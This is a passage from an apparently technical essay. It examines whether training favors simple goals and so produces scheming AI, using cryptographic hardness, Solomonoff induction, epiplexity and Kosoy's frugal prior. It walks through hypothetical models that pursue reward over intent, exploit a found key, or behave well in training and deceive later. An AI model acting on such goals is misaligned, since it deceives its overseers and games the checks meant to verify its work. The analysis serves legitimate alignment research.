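Nora Belrose, an AI researcher and a critic of arguments that AI systems will scheme, rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction for another reason. She points out that deep learning adjusts the numbers in an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. In her view, weighting schemes based on program length therefore don't apply to it.

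Hubinger replied that such schemes are easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size. Bushnaq's padded programs are one way to do this, so a fixed size alone doesn't rule out a preference for short descriptions. The hardness objection applies even if Belrose is wrong about this, because padding the programs doesn't make them easier to search.

Belrose does think networks favor simple functions. By "simple" she means something like "low frequency", which roughly means that the output changes slowly as the input changes. A function can have a short description without being simple in this sense. For example, the parity of a 100-bit input can be computed in one line of code, but it flips whenever any single bit does. She sees no reason to expect the preference for low-frequency functions to lead to deception, and thinks it may even be good news.

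Hubinger disagreed, writing that essentially all his hope about networks' inductive biases comes from their being unlike a true simplicity prior, which weights hypotheses by description length. Belrose answered that she had not meant Solomonoff's prior, and that she would be shocked if networks' biases had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. They therefore agree that training is not Solomonoff induction, but disagree about whether networks' actual biases favor deceptive models.

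Carlsmith summarizes an argument that a true simplicity prior could be dangerous in a search with no time limit. The shortest program that produces a required output might simulate a universe with very simple physical laws. Agents could evolve in that universe, work out that someone is using the program's output, and supply the required data as part of a plan of their own. Carlsmith thinks such arguments deserve little if any weight. They also depend on enormous running times, whereas a network of fixed size performs a limited number of operations for each output.

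In a later exchange with Belrose, Hubinger wrote that Kolmogorov complexity captures some important facts about how networks generalize and is "egregiously wrong" in other areas. Pseudorandom functions are a clear case where it is wrong. He therefore doesn't hold the strongest version of the third premise, which is the one that hardness refutes. But in his talk he ranks goals by the length of their code, so the argument requires a reason to believe that this measure works for goals.

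### A reward with a hidden part

Suppose developers reward a model for each text it writes. Ninety percent of the reward depends on visible quality, and ten percent depends on a pseudorandom function of the text with a secret key. If q is the quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and F_s is a pseudorandom function that outputs 0 or 1, the reward is

r = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × F_s(text).

A learner sees many texts with their rewards and has to predict the reward of new ones. Suppose a fast program of 20,000 bits computes the quality of a text, and an efficient learner can learn to compute it from examples. For F_s we can use the cipher from earlier sections, whose code and key take 5,128 bits.

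Of two programs in the Solomonoff mixture, the shorter computes the quality and treats the rest of the reward as a coin toss. The longer one also contains the cipher and the key, so its starting weight is 2^5,128 times smaller. But the shorter program gives each actual reward a probability of one half, so its weight halves with every text, while the longer program's weight stays the same. After about 5,128 texts, the longer program has the greater weight, and the mixture increasingly predicts both parts of the reward. If the cipher is already known and only the key is missing, the longer program catches up after about 128 texts.

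An efficient learner never reaches this point. The best it can do is learn the quality and add the average bonus, which gives a prediction of 0.9 × q + 0.05. This prediction is off by 0.05 on every text, so its average squared error is 0.0025. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prediction still accounts for about 96 percent of the variance in the reward, and the remaining 4 percent looks like noise to the learner.

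The proof is the earlier reduction from a learner to a distinguisher. If a truly random function set the bonuses, no learner could get an average squared error below 0.0025 on new texts, so a learner with noticeably lower error on the real rewards could be used to distinguish the cipher from a random function.

The same limit applies to a model that writes texts to earn the reward, if each text responds to a new prompt and the function takes the prompt as part of its input, so that the model can't simply repeat a text that earned the bonus before. A model with the key could draft ten versions of each text and submit one that earns the bonus, failing to find one for only about one prompt in a thousand. Efficient training can't produce a model that does this without being given the key, because its success would again distinguish the cipher from a random function. The trained model gets the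 bonus about half the time. The bonus also hardly affects what the model learns about quality, because its average over a batch of 10,000 texts typically differs from 0.05 by only about 0.0005.

If we predicted the model's goal from the shortest exact description of the rewards, we would expect it to value quality plus the keyed bonus, but training can't give it that goal with the key built in. Training could instead give it a goal that refers to the bonus without containing the key, such as "get as much reward as possible". During training, this model would write the same texts as one that cares only about quality, because neither can compute the bonus. If it later found the key in a file, it would start to choose texts that earn the bonus, while the other model would carry on as before. Hardness rules out neither goal, and both models earn the same rewards in training.

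### Limits of the objection

The theorems about pseudorandom functions depend on a randomly chosen secret key, which the goals in dispute don't have. The goal "collect gold coins", for example, is made of ordinary concepts. A model that represents its surroundings well already has a concept of gold coins, so training would only need to connect that concept to the model's planning.

Cryptographic hardness doesn't apply to the very shortest goals. Suppose the rest of the model is in place and 20 bits are enough to specify its goal. A computer could then test all of the roughly one million candidates. A hard family of functions needs keys long enough to make such a search infeasible. The shorter an unintended goal is, the less reason cryptography gives to think that training can't find it.

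Although gradient descent doesn't test candidates one at a time, it may still miss short descriptions for reasons unrelated to cryptography. In the staircase example, it learned the function with the longer description an estimated ten thousand times faster than the one with the shorter description. To apply such results to goals, one would have to show that connecting a concept to a model's planning resembles finding a few hidden bits among many.

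The theorems also concern whether a learner can predict new data from the same source. Hubinger compares an intended model and a deceptive model that both predict such data perfectly, and asks which one training will select. An efficient learner that fails on every cipher may still prefer the shortest description among the functions it can find, or it may prefer functions for some unrelated reason, and the hardness theorems are compatible with either.

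An experiment by Belrose and Pope (2024) shows that ordinary training may not produce a function even when gradient descent can find it. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on a separate validation set. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on held-out test data. Their weights were often quite close to those of networks that generalize. Gradient descent can therefore find networks that don't generalize, but ordinary training arrives at ones that do. So even a proof that training can find a deceptive model would not settle whether ordinary training produces one.

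Hardness can also rule out a goal that developers want. Suppose they train a model to approve only payment orders that carry a valid authentication tag, computed from the order with a secret key. The training examples include valid orders and forgeries with random tags, but the model doesn't get the key. The intended rule has a short description, yet no efficient learner can find it from the examples. The model will instead rely on anything else that separates the two groups, such as the wording of the orders. It will then approve forgeries that copy the wording of valid orders. The developers could solve this by giving the model a program that checks tags.

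In this case, the intended goal is too hard to learn, so the network learns an easier, unintended one. The departure from Solomonoff induction that gives Hubinger hope can therefore also make matters worse. Whether it helps depends on which goals gradient descent finds easily, which the theorems about ciphers don't cover.

### The premises that remain

The third premise fails as a general rule, because a network trained on a cipher's labels doesn't learn the function with the shortest description, even with enough data to identify it. The rule might still hold among the functions that training can find, but that would need separate evidence. The second premise could still hold if "simpler" means something other than having a shorter description. Hardness doesn't affect the claims that several goals fit the training data and that some unintended goals have shorter descriptions.

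However, losing the third premise changes how much a difference in length matters. Carlsmith estimates how large the difference could be for a network with a trillion parameters (weights). If one percent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and there are at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving one out would save no more than a millionth of the network.

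Even this overstates the saving, because a deceptive model also needs the concept of honesty to understand and imitate what its developers want. A simpler goal saves only on the parameters that point the model's planning at one concept instead of another. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), so 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, the shortest possible goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with a typical one.

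Fifty parameters are a tiny share of a trillion, but in the Solomonoff mixture, a difference of 50 bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^50, which would almost completely determine the outcome. Whether Carlsmith's difference is negligible or decisive therefore depends on whether training favors each saved bit as strongly as the mixture does. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, and the failure on ciphers shows that the analogy with Solomonoff induction isn't enough to justify it. Without this exponential weighting, the fourth premise could be true and make little difference to the outcome.

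Carlsmith also doubts that models differ only in their goals. A schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, and this reasoning may need extra parameters. If it needs more than 50, they would cancel the saving in his example.

He also points out that if training selects the shortest long-term goal regardless of the path it takes, that goal need not be related to anything in the training data. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the shortest, a model trained only on collecting gold coins would end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this odd prediction. Cryptography gives no reason to think such a goal is hard to find, but it's also not evident why training on gold coins would move gradient descent toward it. Hubinger's talk contains a separate argument for deception that avoids this problem. In that argument, the model's long-term goal develops from whatever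 it learned to pursue early in training, and the comparison depends on how much each step improves performance, not on the length of the goal's description.

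## Can the argument be rebuilt on what training can find?

Defenders of the simplicity argument can replace program length with a measure of simplicity suited to a learner with limited time. Such a measure may well exist, since training favors some functions over others. But it would have to meet three conditions. It must not count pseudorandom functions as simple, because training can't find them. People must be able to compute or estimate it, since otherwise nobody could use it to make predictions. And it must rank some unintended goal as simpler than the intended one, or the argument's conclusion doesn't follow.

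### Short programs that also run fast

Some participants in online debates about scheming say they had fast programs in mind when they wrote about simple goals. The best-known simplicity measure that favors fast programs is the speed prior. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that Solomonoff's mixture assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Penalizing slow programs deals with such data, but a cipher's labels are easy to compute with the key, so the cipher's penalty in the earlier calculation was only about 30 bits. Fixed limits on program length, memory and running time have the same weakness, because a program that contains the key can stay within them.

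These measures are also hard to use. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy notes that adding time limits to Solomonoff's prior typically gives agents that are computable but still intractable. Hirahara and Nanashima's efficient universal predictor doesn't help, because it works only if ciphers are insecure.

We could instead penalize programs for the time it takes to find them, but measuring that time by Levin's universal search would also rule out functions that are easy to learn. Universal search would need at least 2^128 steps to find a 128-bit key. But it could need 2^203 steps to find a conjunction on 128 input bits, because picking one out takes about 203 bits, while crossing out violated requirements finds it in almost no time. How long a function takes to find depends on the search method, and training doesn't search by brute force.

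A penalty on running time also counts against schemers, which have to reason about when to behave well, but the effect is small. If each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, a schemer that did a thousand times as much computation as an honest model would be penalized only about 10 bits more. In Carlsmith's example, a simpler goal could save up to 50 bits. The schemer could therefore still rank above the honest model, but this measure counts ciphers as simple, so it gives little reason to expect training to follow its ranking.

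### A prior over learnable hypotheses

Another option is to leave out every hypothesis that no efficient algorithm can learn. This is easy for a small class. For example, we could list only the conjunctions and give less weight to those with more requirements. The list would contain no ciphers, and anyone could compute the weights, but conjunctions are far too limited to describe the world or most goals.

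Kosoy is looking for a class that is both large and learnable. The proposal is for a *frugal universal prior*, a way of weighting hypotheses about an environment that has four properties:

- Hypotheses with shorter descriptions have more weight.
- The hypotheses include models sophisticated enough for the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal way to act.
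- If no action is irreversible, an efficient algorithm can learn to act well in the true environment, with a good limit on how much reward it loses along the way.

Kosoy presents finding such a prior as an open problem. Efficient algorithms exist for some narrower priors, such as those over environments with few states. But these priors usually don't give simple hypotheses more weight, can't represent sophisticated models, and assume that every action is reversible.

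The third property doesn't exclude ciphers. If an environment rewards an agent for predicting a cipher's labels, a hypothesis that contains the key makes it easy to work out the best action. Only the fourth property could exclude ciphers, depending on how much loss it allows.

Kosoy shows that the limit can't be too strict. Suppose an environment gives a reward only after the agent enters a secret password of n+1 bits. The environment takes about n bits to describe, but the agent needs about 2^n steps to find the password, however much computing power it has. Any limit that covers such environments must therefore allow losses that grow exponentially with description length.

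A cipher differs from a password because about 148 labels are enough to determine the key, so the obstacle is computation, not missing information. An exponential limit on mistakes would still cover the cipher and let hypotheses with 128-bit keys stay in the prior, but it would allow about 2^128 mistakes, which is no guarantee in practice. A polynomial limit, applied only to prediction tasks without passwords, would exclude the cipher's whole family. With either limit, a short description alone no longer implies that a learner will soon find the function.

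To get all four properties, Kosoy suggests replacing arbitrary programs with a new language for describing hypotheses. One candidate language builds large environments from small ones, either by combining parts that don't interact or by arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. An efficient algorithm can find the best way to act in any environment written in this language, but Kosoy leaves limits on how difficult learning is to further research. A goal that is short in one such language may be long in another, so we can't rank goals this way until someone settles on a language.

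Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers and similar systems are already learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior. Online discussions include a related suggestion. Transformers can in principle express any program, and complexity theory implies that they can't learn all of them, but their success on many kinds of data suggests that the learnable ones form a large class with a fairly simple definition. A description of this class would automatically exclude pseudorandom functions, but until someone provides one, we can't tell which of two goals comes first in the class.

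A learner can have a rich model of the world even if its goals come from a restricted class. Voitovych and colleagues consider a learner that can draw likely continuations of the inputs it has seen, as a language model does, and can call a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function in a class. If the continuations are accurate, an efficient algorithm learns to label the inputs, however complicated the process that generates them. Over T inputs, it makes at most about √(d × T) more mistakes than the best function in the class, where d is the class's VC dimension. For d = 100 and a million inputs, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes, or one percent of the inputs, ignoring constants. The result covers only label prediction, so it doesn't determine which of two goals a learner adopts when both give the same labels.

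### Structure that a bounded observer can see

Finzi and colleagues define a measure they call *epiplexity*, for "epistemic complexity". It is meant to capture how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. They consider programs that assign a probability to every possible data set and can do so within T steps. Among these, they choose the program P that minimizes

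length of P + average log loss of P on the data.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure the program captures. The program's average log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much remains unpredictable to it.

This gives the answer we want for a pseudorandom generator with a random seed. If the generator is secure, a million bits of output have a time-bounded entropy of almost exactly a million bits and an epiplexity close to a small constant, because the best program treats the output as coin flips.

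For a cipher with a fixed key, by contrast, a program that treats N labels as coin flips has a loss of N bits, while the program that contains the cipher and the key is 5,128 bits long and has no loss. With more than about 5,128 labels, the definition selects the program with the key and counts 5,128 bits of structure that no efficient learner could extract. As with the speed prior, the time limit does not cover the search for the key. Finzi and colleagues use such programs in their proof that epiplexity can grow without limit if one-way functions exist.

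In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks, which avoids this problem. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the average excess is 1 bit and the estimate is a million bits. For a secure cipher, the loss on new labels never falls noticeably, so the estimate is about zero even if the key is fixed. They also mention that one could restrict the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach.

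The other method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It is more rigorous than the simpler method but typically takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly.

The measurements distinguish between data sources with equal program length. In one experiment, networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state after 48 updates under a fixed rule. Each rule takes eight bits to specify. Rule 15 produced little epiplexity and little entropy, because the networks soon predicted it perfectly. Rule 30 had high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because its output looked random to the networks throughout training. Rule 54 had high epiplexity, because the loss kept falling slowly as training continued.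 Among natural data, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random to the networks.

However, epiplexity can't rank goals as it stands, because it is a property of data, and two goals that fit the same training data have the same epiplexity on them. We would need a separate data set for each goal, with examples on which the goals differ. We would also have to include the time-bounded entropy, since a goal whose choices look random has almost no epiplexity and would otherwise count as one of the simplest. We would also want to know how much a goal adds to what the network has already learned. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity relative to a given model that could measure this, but they leave its use to future work.

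The amount of computation can also change the result. In another experiment with rule 54, networks given little computation learned many approximate regularities, such as how moving patterns collide. Above a certain amount, a network that worked through the updates one at a time suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. A network with too little computation may therefore need a longer program than the one that generated the data. It might likewise learn many rules of thumb where a short goal would fit.

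### Simplicity relative to learned concepts

What is easy to learn depends on what a learner already knows. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) gives an example from ancient astronomy. Hellenistic astronomers calculated with ruler-and-compass constructions, and with those tools, the most efficient way to compute the planets' positions in the sky was to break their paths into circular motions. A sun-centered model is arguably simpler, but it was less efficient for them. Endress argues that mental representations and how people learn them similarly depend on the available tools.

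We can measure the difficulty of a goal for a network by the number of further training steps the network needs, starting from its current weights, before it reliably acts on that goal. This difficulty depends on the order in which the network learns concepts under gradient descent. In the staircase functions described earlier, each product the network learns makes the next one easier to learn. *Leap complexity*, the number of new variables the network has to find at once, is a measure of this kind for a network that starts with no concepts.

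Pseudorandom functions score high on this measure, because an efficient training run that starts without information about the key never learns them. They can score low for a network that already has the key, perhaps because the key appeared in a file in the training data. This is the right result, since such a network might need very little further training to learn them. We can estimate the score of other functions by training copies of the network and counting steps.

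A simplified model shows how the concepts a network already has can affect which of two goals it learns, even if the goals are equally short. Suppose the network already has two internal signals about each possible answer. One is +a if the answer would get a high score and −a otherwise. The other is +b if the answer is what the user intends and −b otherwise. Training puts a weight on each signal, starting from zero, and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum equals the label, which is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. In the training data, both signals always have the same sign as the label.

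With squared error, every step of gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio a to b. Once the sum equals the label, the error is zero and training stops. The score signal then supplies

a²/(a² + b²)

of the output. If it is twice as strong as the other signal, it supplies 80 percent. When the two signals later disagree, the network always sides with the score.

Each goal uses a single weight in this example, so the number of parameters can't explain the outcome. A signal only ten percent stronger would still prevail whenever the two disagreed, although the output would be close to zero. A small advantage can therefore be decisive even without the exponential weighting of Solomonoff induction. But in this model the advantage comes from the strength of an existing concept, so it could just as easily favor the intended goal.

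### One pair of goals under four measures

Suppose an assistant writes programs and automated tests score them. In training, the tests are accurate and the assistant can't tamper with them, so the goals "do what the user intends" and "obtain a high score" lead to the same programs. The goals lead to different programs later, when a faulty test rejects the program the user wants.

If we measure simplicity by length and running time, we need to know how many bits it takes to point to each concept and how much computation each goal requires. Checking a program against tests may be quicker than working out what someone meant. But a network of fixed size does about as much arithmetic for one token as for another, so a difference in running time would appear mainly when the network writes out its reasoning before answering. If reasoning about the user's intentions took ten times as long, the penalty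 would be only about three bits, and a small difference in length could cancel it.

A restricted prior ranks the goals clearly if only one of them belongs to the learnable class. A network trained only on code and test results might be unable to represent what a user intends, and so could only learn to seek a high score. A large language model probably represents both concepts, because people often write about intentions and scores. Which goal ranks higher then depends on the network's internal language.

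The two goals have equal epiplexity on the training data, because the data are the same for both. To separate them, we would need examples with faulty tests, labeled once according to the user's intention and once according to the score. We could then measure how much the network learns from each set of labels. A goal's complexity relative to learned concepts depends on how strongly the network represents each concept and how easily training can connect it to the network's choice of actions. The table gives the result for each measure.

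| Measure | Excludes pseudorandom functions? | Can we estimate it? | Which goal is simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length and running time | No | Not efficiently in general | Depends on unmeasured lengths and running times |
| Prior over a learnable class | Yes, if the limit on losses is strict enough | Only for classes someone has described | Clear if only one goal is in the class |
| Epiplexity plus time-bounded entropy | Yes with random keys; with fixed keys, only if the models come from training | Yes, from loss curves | A tie on shared data; otherwise unmeasured |
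| Training cost given learned concepts | Yes, unless the network has the key | Yes, by training copies | Depends on the network's concepts and their strength |

We can use cryptography to rank some other pairs of goals, such as those in the earlier examples of the keyed bonus and the authentication tags. For goals made of ordinary concepts, we have to measure the ranking.

### Is the new argument circular?

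A skeptic can object that if "simple" means "easy for training to find", then "training finds simple goals" is true by definition. Whatever goal a network ended up with, a defender could say afterwards that it must have been the simplest. The version of the argument based on program length didn't have this problem, because the length of a goal's program doesn't depend on what training does. That is also why the theorems about ciphers could count against that version.

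The reply is that we can measure a goal's cost in one setting and use it to predict the outcome in another. Leap complexity is an example, because anyone can calculate it from a function's formula before training starts. It gives an estimate of the number of steps, and an experiment can show that the estimate is wrong. For goals, a test could work as follows:

1. Take many pairs of harmless goals, such as sorting objects by color and sorting them by shape.
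2. Train copies of a network on examples that separate the two goals in each pair, and record how many steps each goal takes.
3. Train new copies only on examples where the goals agree, then check which one they follow when the goals conflict.

The claim that training favors goals that are easier to learn isn't true by definition. It would be false for these networks if they learned the easier goal no more often than the other.

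Finzi and colleagues report some evidence that epiplexity measured in one setting can be informative in another. They trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first gave the data higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks that had learned from that order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and judged more accurately which side was ahead. But this is evidence about which data teach useful structure, and they didn't test which of two goals a network adopts. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

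*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for understanding and measuring the main factors that influence learning, so that developers can use them to control the result. With a reliable measure of this kind, developers could also make the intended goal easier for training to find, for instance by teaching the relevant concepts first.

The test would be hardest to apply to deceptive goals. A schemer behaves well on every training example, so no training labels separate its goal from the intended one. Researchers could train a copy on examples of a schemer's later misbehavior, but the number of steps would measure only how quickly a network learns to imitate that behavior. Developing a hidden goal and deciding to conceal it might take far more training, or far less. Researchers would therefore have to base predictions about schemers on a pattern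 found in other goals. The rankings might also change as networks grow, as they did for the two ways of predicting rule 54, so researchers would have to repeat the measurements at several sizes.
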